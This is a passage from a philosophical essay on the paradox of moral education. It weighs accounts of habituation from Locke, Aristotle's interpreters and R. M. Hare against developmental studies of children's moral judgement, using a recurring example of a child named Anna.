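Harðarson believes that Locke had already supplied what Peters was missing. Locke thought that people act to relieve their strongest uneasiness, even when they believe another action would be better. A drunkard knows that he is ruining his health and his estate, but he misses his companions and his usual drink, so he goes to the tavern. But people can put off acting on a desire and think about it first. Thinking can make the drunkard uneasy about the money he owes, for instance, and if that uneasiness is stronger than his craving, he will stay at home.

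According to Harðarson, Locke thought people have to learn this kind of self-control, and that adults teach it by instilling "autonomy-friendly habits". Locke recommended mathematics because it trains the mind to follow an argument. He wanted parents to reason with children almost as soon as they can talk, and warned that "slavish Discipline makes a slavish Temper". For example, Anna's father might ask her to wait a minute before she answers an insult, and she might eventually do so without being asked. Locke's account improves on Peters's because the habit itself gives her a chance to reason. It may also help with the passions, since Locke wanted children to enjoy being treated as rational creatures and to take pride in it.

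Harðarson admits that Locke's *Essay concerning Human Understanding* does not explicitly say that people need the right habits for deliberation to guide them well. He draws this condition from Locke's other works, which give a large role to love of praise and fear of disgrace. So what Anna considers when she pauses depends on whose praise she wants. Harðarson accepts that some people who care about honour merely conform to the norms around them, but thinks that the habit of stopping to think at least gives them a chance to do more.

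Some scholars think Locke saw the pause as a voluntary act each time, while Harðarson favours the view that it is mostly habitual. If it is habitual, Anna may stop to think only because her father trained her to, and her thoughts may come from him as well. At sixteen, she might see her friends mocking a new girl, pause to think for a minute and then join in. Whether she has reasoned depends on whether anything she thought of in that minute could have changed her mind.

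## Does the paradox disappear if habituation is not mindless?

The most popular reply to the paradox of moral education is that it rests on a false picture of habituation as mere drill. Sensible parents also talk, point things out and ask questions, so a child can begin to think about what she is doing while she practises it. If adults relied on drill alone, it would be hard to see how she could later think for herself. This reply largely explains how habit can lead to reason, but it does much less to show that adults have a right to shape a child, because they still choose what to point out.

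### Where the picture of drill comes from

Vigani traces the view that habituation is mindless to two distinctions in Aristotle. Aristotle placed the virtues of character in the non-rational part of the soul, so many readers think habituation involves no thinking. He also contrasted habit with teaching, which leads some to think it involves no instruction. If both readings are right, habituation turns children into what Kristjánsson, using a phrase that probably goes back to William James, calls "walking bundles of habit". Kristjánsson asks how such people could still reflect critically on anything.

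Vigani concludes that there is no paradox of moral education at all, but she argues only against this psychological puzzle and does not address the moral one.

She seems right that training the non-rational part of the soul need not be thoughtless, since on Aristotle's account emotions not only respond to reason but also contain thoughts. Kristjánsson (2021), in *Reason and intuition in Aristotle's moral psychology*, gives the example of a student who hears a teacher lavish praise on a classmate for inferior work. The student is jealous because she thinks she deserved the praise more, and she could not think that without the ideas about fair treatment she picked up earlier. So if Anna is jealous when Sam gets the larger biscuit, her father can't do much about the jealousy without affecting what she thinks Sam deserves.

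### Practice with a guide

Nancy Sherman set out the best-known version of the reply in *The Fabric of Character* (1989). According to Curren, she argued that if children only repeated good acts mechanically, the change from childhood to moral maturity would be "mysterious". She concluded that practice has to engage the child's judgement from the beginning. An adult coaches the child by describing what to notice in a situation and how one might feel about it, and the child gradually learns to do this for herself. Sherman compares the child to a young string player who becomes aware of different aspects of her playing as her teacher describes them. In time she wants her playing to have qualities she could not have imagined before the lessons.

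Suppose Anna, now five, has built a tower and Sam knocks it over. She is furious and wants to hit him. Her father says, "He tripped. Look, he's holding his knee." If she looks, she learns something about Sam, and also that anger should depend on whether the other person meant to do it. The next time somebody breaks something of hers, she might check whether it was an accident before she gets angry. Her father has changed her anger by changing what she looks for, rather than by training her to suppress it.

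Sherman's description of coaching is more convincing than her argument that early practice must take this form. She reasons that if practical wisdom is part of the goal, the whole process has to reflect it. But many children start learning to read by reciting the alphabet, which means nothing to them, and they go on to understand novels. Perhaps a thoughtful adult could also emerge from a fairly thoughtless start. Kristjánsson notes that Sherman's reading rests more on the wish to make Aristotle's theory coherent and psychologically plausible than on his text. On the standard reading, Aristotle describes an early stage of "pretty mindless" socialisation. Still, a learner who has no idea what she is aiming at cannot notice her own mistakes, so it is reasonable to expect some thought to enter early.

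Sherman returned to the subject in a chapter of *Virtue Ethics and Moral Education*, edited by Carr and Steutel (1999), where she says that beginners usually start from rough rules, such as that facing the enemy is generally courageous, and that people learn a great deal from the stories of those who have had to make hard choices. In one class on naval ethics, a former fighter pilot in his flight suit dimmed the lights and briefed the students for 40 minutes on an imaginary bombing mission, and then they discussed courage. The briefing presumably made some of them feel a little of the fear, and the discussion gave them a way to think about it. An adult can influence a child in both ways, so it is misleading to ask whether habituation is rational or non-rational as if it had to be entirely one or the other.

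### Learning virtue as a skill

In *Intelligent Virtue* (2011), the philosopher Julia Annas compares acquiring a virtue to acquiring a practical skill, which she distinguishes from routine. A commuter who drives the same way to work every day has a routine, which stops working if the road closes. A skilled person can respond to situations she has never met before, so she cannot have learned the skill by copying her teacher's movements exactly.

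According to Curren, Annas thinks the learner has to trust from the start that the teacher is doing the right thing, and has to want to understand what she herself is doing. Annas calls this desire to understand the "drive to aspire". It makes the learner ask which parts of the teacher's example matter, and the teacher has to answer with reasons, which let the learner carry on in new circumstances.

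For example, when a neighbour breaks her leg, seven-year-old Anna and her father take the woman some soup. If Anna only copied him, she might take soup to the next neighbour in trouble, a man locked out of his house. If her father has explained that the woman could not get to the shops, Anna can see that the soup gave the woman what she needed, and she might offer the man their telephone instead. She has learned a reason by doing the act and hearing it explained at about the same time, so she never had to exchange a finished habit for a separate ability to reason.

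Annas's comparison works well for acts like this one, where most people agree on what helps. It is less clear where the drive to aspire comes from. Curren suggests that a learner's need for reasons grows out of a basic need to direct her own life, while the direction in which she tries to improve depends on her trust in the teacher and her wish to belong. If he is right, Anna's curiosity is her own, but much of what she becomes curious about comes from her father.

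### "Please" and "thank you"

Vigani published the most detailed recent version of the reply in 2024. She chose the habit of saying "please" and "thank you" because it looks like the best candidate for a virtuous habit that children acquire without thinking. Her argument depends on what children are doing while adults prompt them, correct them and model the words.

At two, Anna has heard "thank you" many times and has probably imitated it now and then. Her grandmother hands her a toy bus, and her father asks, "What do you say?" He has not told her the answer, so she has to realise that something is missing, work out what it is and supply it. Vigani points out that Curzer, who wants no instruction in habituation, allows for guidance of this kind. He says an adult might merely stop learners from acting wrongly and let them discover the right act for themselves.

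A year later, Anna takes the toy bus and turns away to play with it. Her grandmother waits, looking at her expectantly, until Anna looks up again. Vigani thinks this wait not only prompts a "thank you" but also brings Anna's attention back to the person who helped her and teaches her not to look away so quickly. Afterwards her father can ask whether she saw how pleased Grandma was. Before they go into a shop, he might quietly remind her to find her manners, so that she goes in already looking out for the person behind the counter.

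Anna will probably come to feel slightly ashamed when someone has to remind her, and proud when nobody does. Vigani explains this by the child's wish to act in keeping with her idea of who she is. Threats are largely unnecessary because Anna learned the words from people she loves and thinks of using them as something that people like her do. Vigani also notes that parents often use sticker charts for potty training but not for thanks, and she thinks they are right. She cites experiments, including one by Warneken and Tomasello on 20-month-olds, which suggest that external rewards weaken a child's own inclination to help. Praise, which can be as small as a wink or a remark on the way home, does not seem to do this, because children hear it as news that they have done well and do not feel controlled by it.

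As Anna gets older, adults can talk with her about gratitude, respect and what people are entitled to expect, while she keeps practising. She may then see the point of what she has been saying. The philosopher Sarah Buss, whom Vigani quotes, thinks that children who learn such manners learn that human beings deserve respect. At ten, Anna might thank a bus driver when she is travelling alone, simply because he has done something for her.

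This is a believable account of how a trained response could become a considered one, but the evidence for it is fairly thin. Vigani relies on what caregivers tend to do and on advice in parenting magazines and blogs, and she does not claim that most parents manage it consistently. She also accepts that coercion, manipulation or conditioning could produce the same polite words. So she has shown that habituation can include reflection, which answers anyone who believes it never can, but not that it usually does.

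It also matters what the child reflects on. The question "What do you say?" has one right answer, and Anna only has to work out which words she owes, not whether she owes any. At first this exercises her memory and attention more than her judgement. She would be closer to judging for herself if Sam grabbed her bus and gave it back, and her father then asked whether she ought to thank him.

### What athletes learn to see

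Vigani finds further support in research on sport. Expert cricket batters can tell a good deal about where a ball will bounce from the bowler's movements before the ball is released. In a 1987 study of a racquet sport, Bruce Abernethy and David Russell concluded that novices have the same information available but do not know how to use it. Researchers call the experts' ability perceptual-cognitive expertise, and athletes can train it. Baseball players at Duke University watch pitches in virtual reality and call each one a ball or a strike. After each correct call, the simulation stops the next pitch earlier, so the player has less to judge from.

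Repetition here makes people more perceptive. Vigani infers that habituation into virtue is partly a training of attention, which cannot be mindless because it involves learning what is important in a situation. When things turn out unexpectedly, the learner can also go back over them and ask what she missed, as athletes do when they watch recordings of a match. Vigani borrows the method of guided discovery from physical education. For example, a ski instructor asks the class whether it is better to cross an icy slope standing on both feet or on the downhill foot, and has everyone try it. The instructor already knows the answer but lets the learners find the reason for themselves.

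Even drill in the ordinary sense has its place, since top athletes and musicians do plenty of it. Music also supports Peters's view that people can still review a habit once it is automatic. According to *The Significance of Habit* (2017), some music students learn a piece intellectually as well as with their fingers, so that they can recover if they slip. The article recommends supervising habits in this way more closely when an activity matters more, and so very closely in ethics.

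But batters and skiers can check their judgments against something other than their instructor's opinion, and Anna often cannot. A batter can find out whether the pitch was a strike, and a skier can tell from the slope that she has leaned the wrong way, whatever her instructor believes. Anna can sometimes check hers by watching other people's faces, because her father cannot make her grandmother pleased. But people who have never expected thanks from her show no disappointment when they get none. With them, she has only her father's view of who deserves thanks, and if he is wrong, practice will make her better at applying his mistaken view.

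Seeing more is also different from seeing critically. Kristjánsson observes that craftsmen can develop a fine eye for their work without ever questioning its purpose. A batter who reads every bowler well may never have wondered whether cricket is worth playing. That hardly matters in cricket, but moral education is supposed to produce people who can ask whether their values are worth holding.

### Is this still habituation?

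Curzer would say that much of what these writers describe is teaching under another name. He reads Aristotle's comparison of habituation to a farmer preparing the soil strictly. Farmers prepare the earth before they sow, so habituation comes before instruction and the two activities "are not mingled". Even telling a learner that an act is generous counts as instruction, so he objects that Burnyeat and Sherman have smuggled teaching into habituation. Still, Curzer does not defend drill. He rejects making soldiers stand fast again and again whatever the danger, and Vigani thinks Kristjánsson is mistaken to describe Curzer's account as mindless.

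Vigani replies that Aristotle expects adults to keep up their good habits, so if teaching had to wait for habituation to finish, it would never start. She adds that Aristotle thinks people need teachers to become good by practice, whereas a mechanical process would need only enforcers. This second point is a weak objection to Curzer, because a lyre teacher can move a pupil's hand without explaining anything. A better reply uses Curzer's own view that learners are ready for teaching once they can feel shame. Children can feel shame by about age three, when they still have most of their practising to do. On that timetable, habituation would have to work without teaching for only a few years.

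Harley goes further than Curzer and argues that habituation is non-rational throughout. It aims to produce a learner who wants honour and fears shame, like a citizen who stands firm in battle for the sake of his reputation. Such a learner understands "noble" only as "honourable", and teaching later supplies the reasons. Harley supports this with Aristotle's theory of science, in which people can know roughly what a thing is before they know its cause. Aristotle's example is thunder, which people recognise as a noise in the clouds without knowing what causes it. Harley thinks that the intellectualists, who attribute more reasoning to the learner, leave too little for teaching to do.

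If Harley is right, the popular reply is unnecessary. Even if Anna learned to say "thank you" only because people think well of polite children, she would have some idea of what is noble, which a later explanation of gratitude could complete. But the account depends heavily on what she is taught. If the people around her admired rudeness to waiters, this habituation would teach her that rudeness is noble, and her teachers would have to replace her idea, not just complete it.

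Bermúdez (2016), in *Practical Reason, Habit, and Care in Aristotle*, takes an intermediate position. Character sets a person's goals, but reason shapes the habituation that forms the character. At first this reason has to belong mostly to the adult. Kristjánsson describes how it could pass to the child. Learners first make their educators' advice their own, then make decisions jointly with them, and finally rely on their own practical wisdom. For example, at five Anna thanks the people her father tells her to thank. At nine she and her father decide together who should get a card after her birthday, and at sixteen she decides without him. We can understand this development without settling whether its early part counts as habituation or teaching.

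### Who decides what the child notices?

Suppose Anna's father does everything that Sherman, Annas and Vigani recommend. He waits while she looks back at her grandmother, asks her what she noticed and gives reasons when she wants them. But he never stops to thank the woman who cleans the playgroup, because it doesn't occur to him that anyone should. Through this thoughtful practice, Anna becomes sensitive to relatives, shopkeepers and bus drivers, but she also learns to overlook the cleaner. Vigani says that training in discernment passes on views about value, and she grants that a habit of saying "thank you" can reveal excessive submissiveness.

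In one respect the reply makes it harder to say what gives anyone the right to shape a child. Drill mainly affects what Anna says and does, and she may drop the words when nobody is listening. Good coaching affects what she notices and counts as a reason, and she is likely to experience the result as her own outlook. A parent who coaches her this way has more influence over her than one who only insists on the words.

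Coaching also makes a child better able to object. If she is used to asking whom she should thank, and why, she may one day ask why nobody thanks the cleaner, while a child who learned to say thank you by drill has less reason to wonder. This is a good argument for preferring coaching to drill, and Annas relies on something like it when she argues that people can come to criticise the communities that taught them. But it doesn't establish what entitles an adult to shape a child in either way.

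Comparing moral education to learning a skill can hide the fact that moral education is imposed. If Anna hates the violin, her parents will probably let her give it up eventually, and if she carries on, it is partly her decision. But she cannot give up learning to respect other people's belongings or to notice what they do for her, and no sensible parent would wait for her to agree. Even good coaching does not give her parents the right to impose these lessons, so that right needs a separate justification.

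Guided discovery also requires language, which limits how early it can start. Vigani admits that an 18-month-old is unlikely to be interested in a discussion of why people say "please". At that age Anna's father can do little more than show her the words and correct her. So the reply shortens the period in which adults shape a child who cannot assess what they are doing, but does not eliminate it. How much remains depends on what very young children can understand.

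## When can children reason about right and wrong?

At three or four, many children will say that hitting is wrong even if a teacher allows it, and some can explain that it hurts. Children take several more years to judge people mainly by their intentions, and at four they are still unsure how to judge unfair shares. The paradox arises only if there is an early period in which children cannot assess the values that adults teach them. Psychologists disagree about when that period ends and whether it ends all at once, and some claim to have found the beginnings of moral judgement in six-month-old babies.

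The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget argued in 1932 that children begin with a morality of constraint, in which rules come from adults and nobody may change them, and only later reason for themselves. The Macmillan textbook chapter *Moral Judgment* describes his best-known test, in which he found that younger children tend to judge an act by the damage it does, while older children think it worse to break one cup while sneaking jam than to break 15 by accident. Kohlberg, whose stages Peters borrowed, extended the theory into adulthood. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, both men thought that young children go through a stage of confusing morality with convention. If so, four-year-old Anna could not tell that taking Sam's truck is a different kind of offence from coming to playgroup in her pyjamas.

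### Hitting and pyjamas

In the 1970s the American psychologist Elliot Turiel began to test whether young children confuse morality with convention. He drew on philosophers to define morality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, he defined moral offences as involving things like harm and injustice. Conventions, such as dress codes, help a group run smoothly. The approach he and his colleagues developed is called social domain theory because it treats morality and convention as separate areas of knowledge that children learn about side by side.

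An interviewer tells the child a one-line story, for example that one child hit another, and asks how bad that was. To find out what the child thinks makes it bad, the interviewer then asks whether it would be all right if the teacher allowed it, if there were no rule against it, or if it happened in another school or country, and why it is wrong. Children who think hitting is wrong only because it is against the rules should change their answer when the rules change.

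Most three-year-olds can apparently tell moral rules from conventions. *How Do Children Socially Learn from Narrative Fiction* refers to more than 100 studies of this distinction and reports that three-year-olds call hitting wrong even where teachers or parents permit it, and give reasons such as "because it hurts". The same children think it fine to call a teacher by her first name if she agrees. *Young Children and Adults Show Differential Arousal to Moral and Conventional Transgressions* reports that three-year-olds also act on the distinction, protesting when a puppet tries to opt out of a moral rule but letting it opt out of a conventional one.

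Smetana, Rote and colleagues, in *Developmental changes and individual differences in young children's moral judgments*, interviewed 70 American children three times in a year, starting when they were between two and a half and four. Even at the first interview, the children distinguished moral from conventional offences on nearly every question. But their understanding that a moral offence is wrong whatever an authority says, which matters most for moral reasoning here, was still developing over the year.

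Social domain theorists say children start early because they can see the harm that some acts do. When Anna hits Sam, he cries, and she can work out from his crying what is wrong with hitting. Nobody cries when she wears pyjamas to school, so she needs other people to tell her that it isn't done. This matters for the paradox because it means some of the evidence a child uses to judge right and wrong does not come from the adults who are shaping her.

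### What do the interviews measure?

Recent results are less clear. For *No Fair!*, Yucel, Brence and Vaish (2026) interviewed 62 American four-year-olds over video calls, and asked 30 of them whether an act they had called bad would be okay if their teacher said so. The children answered "not okay" 70% of the time for acts such as hitting or tearing up another child's picture, and 64% of the time for acts such as wearing pyjamas to school, a difference that could be due to chance. Yucel's group had found the same pattern in an earlier study of four-year-olds. The children rated hitting as worse than wearing pyjamas, but they did not treat teachers as having more authority over conventions than over moral rules.

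This result comes from only 30 children, so it does not outweigh a hundred studies. Four-year-olds may also find it hard to imagine a teacher who permits what teachers normally forbid. But in nearly a third of their answers about hitting and similar acts, the children accepted that a teacher could make the act okay. Many of them were evidently still learning that authority cannot make such acts okay, which fits Smetana's finding of growth at about the same age.

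Authority also seems to matter, which the simple distinction leaves out. Nobes and Pawson, in *Children's understanding of social rules and social status*, told 129 children aged four to nine stories in which an adult or a child invented, broke or changed a rule. The children were more willing to let adults break or change rules than to let other children do so, and they thought conventions made by adults were harder to change than those made by children. So Piaget may have been right that young children defer to adults, even if he exaggerated how much.

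Other critics doubt that the interviews pick out a special kind of moral judgement at any age. *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction* (2007) points out that nearly all the evidence came from offences that children might commit in a schoolyard. When adults were asked about other harms for the paper, such as whipping a sailor as a punishment, many more accepted the whipping as a practice of 300 years ago than accepted it today. Sackris, in *Dissolving the Moral-Conventional Distinction*, concludes that philosophers should not rely much on the distinction. Giving it up would be a serious loss for a theory of what morality is, but it matters less here. A child who says that hitting is wrong because it hurts is giving a reason, whether or not psychologists can clearly separate moral reasons from other kinds.

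A harder problem for the paradox is that children could give the same answers because of their upbringing. Anna's father has spent two years telling her that hitting is wrong, and has said almost nothing about pyjamas. If a teacher allowed hitting, Anna might still reject it because she gives more weight to what her father says. She may also have learned to say "because it hurts" from him. But children can understand a reason they first heard from someone else. If Anna objects to a boy pulling a cat's tail, and nobody has mentioned cats to her, she is using the reason and not just repeating it.

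### Helpers and hinderers

Babies who cannot yet talk have had much less time to pick up their parents' phrases. In *Social evaluation by preverbal infants*, Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom (2007) showed infants a wooden shape with eyes that was trying to climb a hill. One character pushed it up from below, and another pushed it back down. An experimenter then offered the baby both characters. Fourteen of the 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper. In further experiments, infants preferred a helper to a neutral character, and a neutral character to a hinderer.

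The three researchers suggested that this capacity might be a biological adaptation and the foundation of moral thought. In a passage quoted by the science journalist Goldman, they said that the babies' evaluations had "one crucial component of genuine moral judgements" because the babies had nothing to gain or lose from what they saw. Hamlin later argued, in *Moral Judgment and Action in Preverbal Infants and Toddlers*, that humans are born with a moral core that stays essentially intact throughout life and limits what experience can change.

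Other laboratories had trouble getting the result. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, took detailed advice from Hamlin on the procedure, and 16 of their 32 infants chose the helper. ManyBabies, a consortium of more than 800 researchers who repeat infant studies on a large scale, then ran the hill experiment with Hamlin's participation. The study, reported by Lucca, Yuen and colleagues in *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, tested 1,018 infants in 37 laboratories and got usable data from 567, aged five and a half to ten and a half months. Of those who saw a character helped or hindered, 49% chose the helper. In a comparison condition, where the characters pushed a lifeless object, 56% chose the one that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance.

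| Study | Ages | Chose the helper |
|---|---|---|
| Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom | 6 and 10 months | 26 of 28 (93%) |
| Schlingloff and colleagues | 14 to 16 months | 16 of 32 (50%) |
| Lucca and colleagues | 5½ to 10½ months | 49% |

In *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) write that the consortium could not tell whether the preference was absent, whether the hill scene was a poor way to detect it, or whether something else, such as the COVID-19 pandemic, had interfered. The wider literature still suggests a modest preference. *Infants' Social Evaluations Revisited* combines 181 results from 4,036 infants and estimates that 64% prefer the character who behaves well. It found no sign of publication bias, but larger studies found smaller effects, so the true figure may be lower.

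The preference also seems fragile where it does appear. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (Woo, Tsang and Hamlin, 2026) used a different scene, in which a toy bear drops a ball and one rabbit returns it while another runs off with it. After watching over video calls, 22 of 24 infants looked longer at the rabbit that had helped. Real parents and playmates are less consistent than these rabbits, and the researchers also tested what happened when one rabbit acted out of character once. When the odd act came after four consistent turns, only 27 of 48 infants looked longer at the more helpful rabbit. When it came first, the researchers found no preference.

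It is also unclear what a preference for helpers shows. *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships* (Pepe, Woo and colleagues, 2026) found that infants take helping as a sign that two characters are close, rather than that the helper is kind in general. A baby who makes this inference understands something about people but has not judged anyone's character.

So the claim that babies have an inborn moral sense has lost its best-known support. Infants may still be born with some liking for helpful behaviour, which would fit the view of some readers of Aristotle that learners need an inborn leaning towards the noble. But even if the original result had held up, it would not have shown that babies reason. A baby who reaches for the helper cannot consider whether helping was right on this occasion, which is the ability that young children lack according to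 the paradox.

### What parents do

If small children can use some reasons, it should matter whether parents offer any. The American psychologist Martin Hoffman distinguished three ways of dealing with a child who has done wrong. Suppose Anna has pushed Sam over. Her father might say "he's crying because you pushed him", which Hoffman called induction. He might threaten to take her home, which is power assertion, or refuse to speak to her, which is love withdrawal. According to *A Narrative Review about Prosocial and Antisocial Behavior in Childhood*, Hoffman thought induction worked best because it makes the child feel guilty out of sympathy for the victim, and so helps her adopt the parent's values.

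Hoffman and Herbert Saltzstein tested this in 1967 by comparing the moral development of 12- and 13-year-olds with how their parents disciplined them. Middle-class children whose mothers often used induction and seldom asserted power tended to show more guilt and to rely more on their own moral judgement. The pattern was much weaker for fathers and for poorer families. *Themes and Theories Revisited* describes early studies that found a similar pattern in how children behaved with peers. Children of assertive parents were more aggressive and domineering, while children whose parents reasoned with them were more helpful.

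Findings like these do not show that the method caused the difference. Parents find it easier to reason with a calm child, and a child who hits people every day will probably hear more shouting. Parents and children also share genes, and parents with less money or time may have less patience for explanations. In 2017 the psychologist Martin Pinquart combined 1,435 studies of parenting and children's aggression and rule-breaking. The links were mostly small or very small, and the strongest were for harsh and manipulative control. Parenting predicted later changes in children's behaviour, but children's behaviour also predicted later changes in parenting.

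The developmental psychologist Grazyna Kochanska distinguished committed compliance, when a child willingly takes up a parent's request and keeps to it without reminders, from situational compliance, when the child cooperates only as long as the parent keeps insisting. With two colleagues, she observed 108 children at 14, 22, 33 and 45 months while their mothers forbade them to touch some attractive toys and asked them to tidy up others. Children who complied willingly were more likely to follow the rules when they were alone, but those who complied only under supervision were not. Two toddlers who behave the same way in front of their parents can therefore be learning different things.

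This finding is also correlational, so a compliant temperament might produce both the willingness and the later good conduct. Even so, it makes somewhat more concrete Peters's worry about habits that disappear when the rewards and punishments behind them stop. A parent could test which kind of habit a child is forming by leaving the room and seeing whether the child still behaves well.

Toddlers may also respond differently to different kinds of rules. *Mothers' Insistence when Prohibiting Infants from Harming Others in Everyday Interactions* reports home observations in which children complied at once in 59% of cases where the mother was stopping them from harming someone, compared with 42% where the danger was to the child and 46% where the issue was practical, such as making a mess. The gap remained when the researchers excluded cases in which the mother physically intervened. The children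 may have sensed that harming others matters more, or they may have picked this up from their mothers' tone of voice.

Psychologists broadly agree that harsh control damages children, but they disagree about the milder kind that nearly all parents use. Some children of firm parents adopt their parents' values and others reject them. *Children's representations of parents account for multifinality in outcomes of parental control* attributes this difference to how children see their parents. On this view, the same "no, give it back" could teach one child that the rule matters and another that her father is against her.

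Experiments can avoid some of these problems, at least over a few minutes. In earlier work, Yucel and colleagues showed that four-year-olds and adults judged an unequal share more harshly when the researchers drew attention to the harm it did, for instance by mentioning that the other child was sad. In 2026 they instead told some children that two characters had worked equally hard to bring out the chalk before one took more of it. Both these children and those who had not heard about the work rated the unequal share at about 6.9 on a nine-point scale of badness.

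Some explanations can therefore change a four-year-old's judgement. "He's sad" did, but "he helped just as much as you did" did not. This is evidence against Peters's view that explanations do not help children at this age. It also suggests that Anna's father should explain what she can already understand and leave what people deserve until later. Nobody has shown that a single remark about a sad child has lasting effects, or that it changes what children do as well as what they say.

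### One stage or several abilities?

Children's judgements about intention also change, but over a longer period. Cushman, Sheketoff and colleagues (2013) found that between the ages of four and eight, children come to judge people more by what they meant to do and less by what happened. This change appears first in how naughty children think someone was, and only later in how much punishment they think the person deserves. Punishment was also the exception in Smetana's interviews, where only the older preschoolers thought moral offences deserved more of it than conventional ones. So when Sam tripped and knocked over Anna's tower, five-year-old Anna might have agreed that he wasn't naughty and still wanted him to lose his turn.

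Some of these changes depend on abilities that are not specifically moral. To see that Sam meant no harm, Anna has to understand that what he knew and wanted may differ from what she knows and wants. Ball and colleagues (2016) found that preschoolers who could recognise another person's false belief were more likely to judge moral offences wrong whatever the rules or authorities say. Empathy was linked to the same judgements, but only among children who were still poor at understanding other minds. Perhaps some children reach these judgements by feeling for the victim and others by thinking about what people believe.

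Children's understanding of fairness develops later still, and may not develop steadily. In earlier work by Yucel's group, four-year-olds thought taking more than one's share was about as bad as wearing pyjamas to school, while six- and eight-year-olds thought it was worse than wearing pyjamas but not as bad as hitting. Most six-year-olds grouped unfair shares with hitting, but four- and eight-year-olds showed no consistent pattern.

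The evidence suggests that children develop several abilities gradually, starting at different ages, so that most children between three and eight can reason about some moral questions but not others. There is little evidence for a single stage before reason with a clear end. The ages are approximate, and many of the studies involved American children, whose parents may talk to them about feelings more than parents elsewhere do.

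Anna's father can start giving her reasons earlier than Piaget, Kohlberg or Peters supposed. But the paradox remains, because it concerns judging the values themselves, and none of these interviews asked a child whether other people's pain should matter to her or whether the rule about other people's belongings is a good one.

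## How did R. M. Hare justify teaching values that children cannot yet assess?

The English moral philosopher R. M. Hare (1919–2002) held that adults may teach children values by non-rational influence if they want the children to grow up able to judge those values for themselves. He argued this in 1964 in a dispute over what indoctrination is, and later added an account of which values adults should teach and why children should feel strongly about them. His answer mainly concerns what gives anyone the right to shape a child, and it matches what many good parents think they are doing. It works less well for a well-meaning parent who raises a child unable to question what she was taught.

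Hare had four children. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare*, he replaced Aristotle's question about what sort of person to be with "What sort of person should I bring up my children to be?"

### Uncertain beliefs or a bad aim?

The dispute began with an essay by the British philosopher John Wilson in *Aims in Education* (1964), which also contains Hare's reply, "Adolescents into Adults". Lang (1971) explains in *The Concept of Indoctrination* that Wilson first considered whether the teacher's methods make teaching indoctrination. Most people associate indoctrination with brainwashing or threats of damnation. But adults have to use non-rational methods with small children, who cannot yet discuss what they ought to do, and Wilson did not want to call all of that indoctrination.

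He concluded that the difference lies in the subject matter. Mathematics and Latin grammar are certain, but religious, political and moral beliefs are not, because a sane and sensible person could know all the relevant facts and arguments and still reject those beliefs. Teaching an uncertain belief as if it were certain closes a child's mind on an open question.

Anna's father does badly on this test. When she was two, he told her that the truck was Sam's without mentioning that some people doubt whether anyone should own property. If moral beliefs are uncertain, the test implies that he indoctrinated her and that nearly every parent does the same. Wilson might have accepted something close to this, since he thought most of the teaching of his day was either indoctrinatory or irrelevant.

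Hare agreed with Wilson that indoctrination is bad, but he asked who counts as sane and sensible. People who teach Catholic doctrine consider themselves sane and sensible and deny that the doctrine is uncertain, so Wilson's test gives them no reason to stop teaching it as fact. Hare added that trying to avoid indoctrination by teaching only the correct doctrine assumes that the teacher knows which doctrine is correct.

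Hare proposed that indoctrination depends on the teacher's aim. He compared himself with the German author of a children's rhyme. The two might use the same methods to teach the same content, but the German wants children to go on taking their morality from their elders, "even after they are dead", while Hare wants them to think about morality for themselves as soon as they can. On his view, indoctrination begins only when adults try to stop children from developing this ability.

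Two fathers at Anna's playgroup might both hand back the truck, frown and say "It's Sam's", though one hopes that his daughter will eventually ask whether the rule is fair and the other hopes that she never will. They would look the same to an observer that morning. Hare thought that teachers' aims eventually affect what they teach too, so the difference would probably show a few years later. When the girls ask why Sam's family has so many more toys, the first father tries to answer and the second changes the subject.

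Hare was thinking mainly of two non-rational influences, environment and example. He wanted children to grow up among adults who live by principles they are willing to apply to everybody, including themselves. If Anna's father asks before he borrows her crayons, she learns that the rule about other people's things protects her too, long before she could follow an argument for it. When she is older, she can decide whether to keep the rule.

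### Would the teacher be pleased?

Hare wrote that at the end of the process the teacher finds he is talking to an equal, who may disagree with everything the teacher has ever said. Only an educator will be pleased by this, so the teacher's expression shows whether he is an educator or an indoctrinator.

Lang finds this almost whimsical, and asks whether we must wait until children have grown up to learn whether anyone indoctrinated them. That would be a serious problem if the expression on a parent's face were the only evidence, but parents can ask themselves much earlier how they would react. Anna's father could imagine her at thirty, telling him that private property is unjust and giving her reasons. He might think she is wrong and still be glad that she had worked it out for herself. If he instead wishes he had been stricter, he has learned something about his aim while she is still four.

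The test works best for values on which thoughtful people differ. If Anna argued at thirty that there is nothing wrong with cruelty, her father should not be pleased, and it would be odd to call him an indoctrinator for being horrified. Hare could reply that nobody who thought clearly would reach that conclusion, so the father would be upset by her bad reasoning, not her independence. But then the father needs some idea of which conclusions clear thinking could lead to, so Hare would be relying on content, as he had criticised Wilson for doing.

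Antony Flew, another British philosopher, thought that the aim test only moves the disagreement to the question of which aims are right. A Catholic school might say that it aims to produce educated Catholics, and that if this involves some indoctrination, indoctrination is not always wrong. Hare can say that such a school has the wrong aim, but he needs an argument for that beyond the definition of indoctrination.

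### Why people need simple rules with feelings attached

A parent with a good aim still needs to know which values to teach, and why a child should feel guilty about breaking a rule that she may later reject. Hare addressed both questions in *Moral Conflicts* (1978), a lecture at Utah State University. According to Burgess-Jackson's *An Annotated Bibliography*, he revised the lecture for his book *Moral Thinking* (1981).

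The lecture begins with a father who has promised to take his children for a picnic on the river at Oxford. A lifelong friend then turns up from Australia, for that afternoon only, and would like to see the colleges. The father decides that he ought, all things considered, to show his friend round, but he still feels bad about breaking his promise to the children. Hare suspects that most of us would think less of a man who could break it "without a twinge".

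Later in the lecture, Hare imagines a more serious case, in which he returns to West Berlin through the Wall with a young woman, Fräulein Schmidt, hidden in his luggage. Her father has already escaped, and if the East German police catch her, they will force her to reveal what he and his friends have been doing. The guards ask Hare what is in the trunk, and he lies. He has no doubt that he ought to lie, yet he feels guilty as well as frightened, and he thinks he would be a worse man if he felt no guilt. He adds that lie detectors work only because most people have had at least this much moral upbringing.

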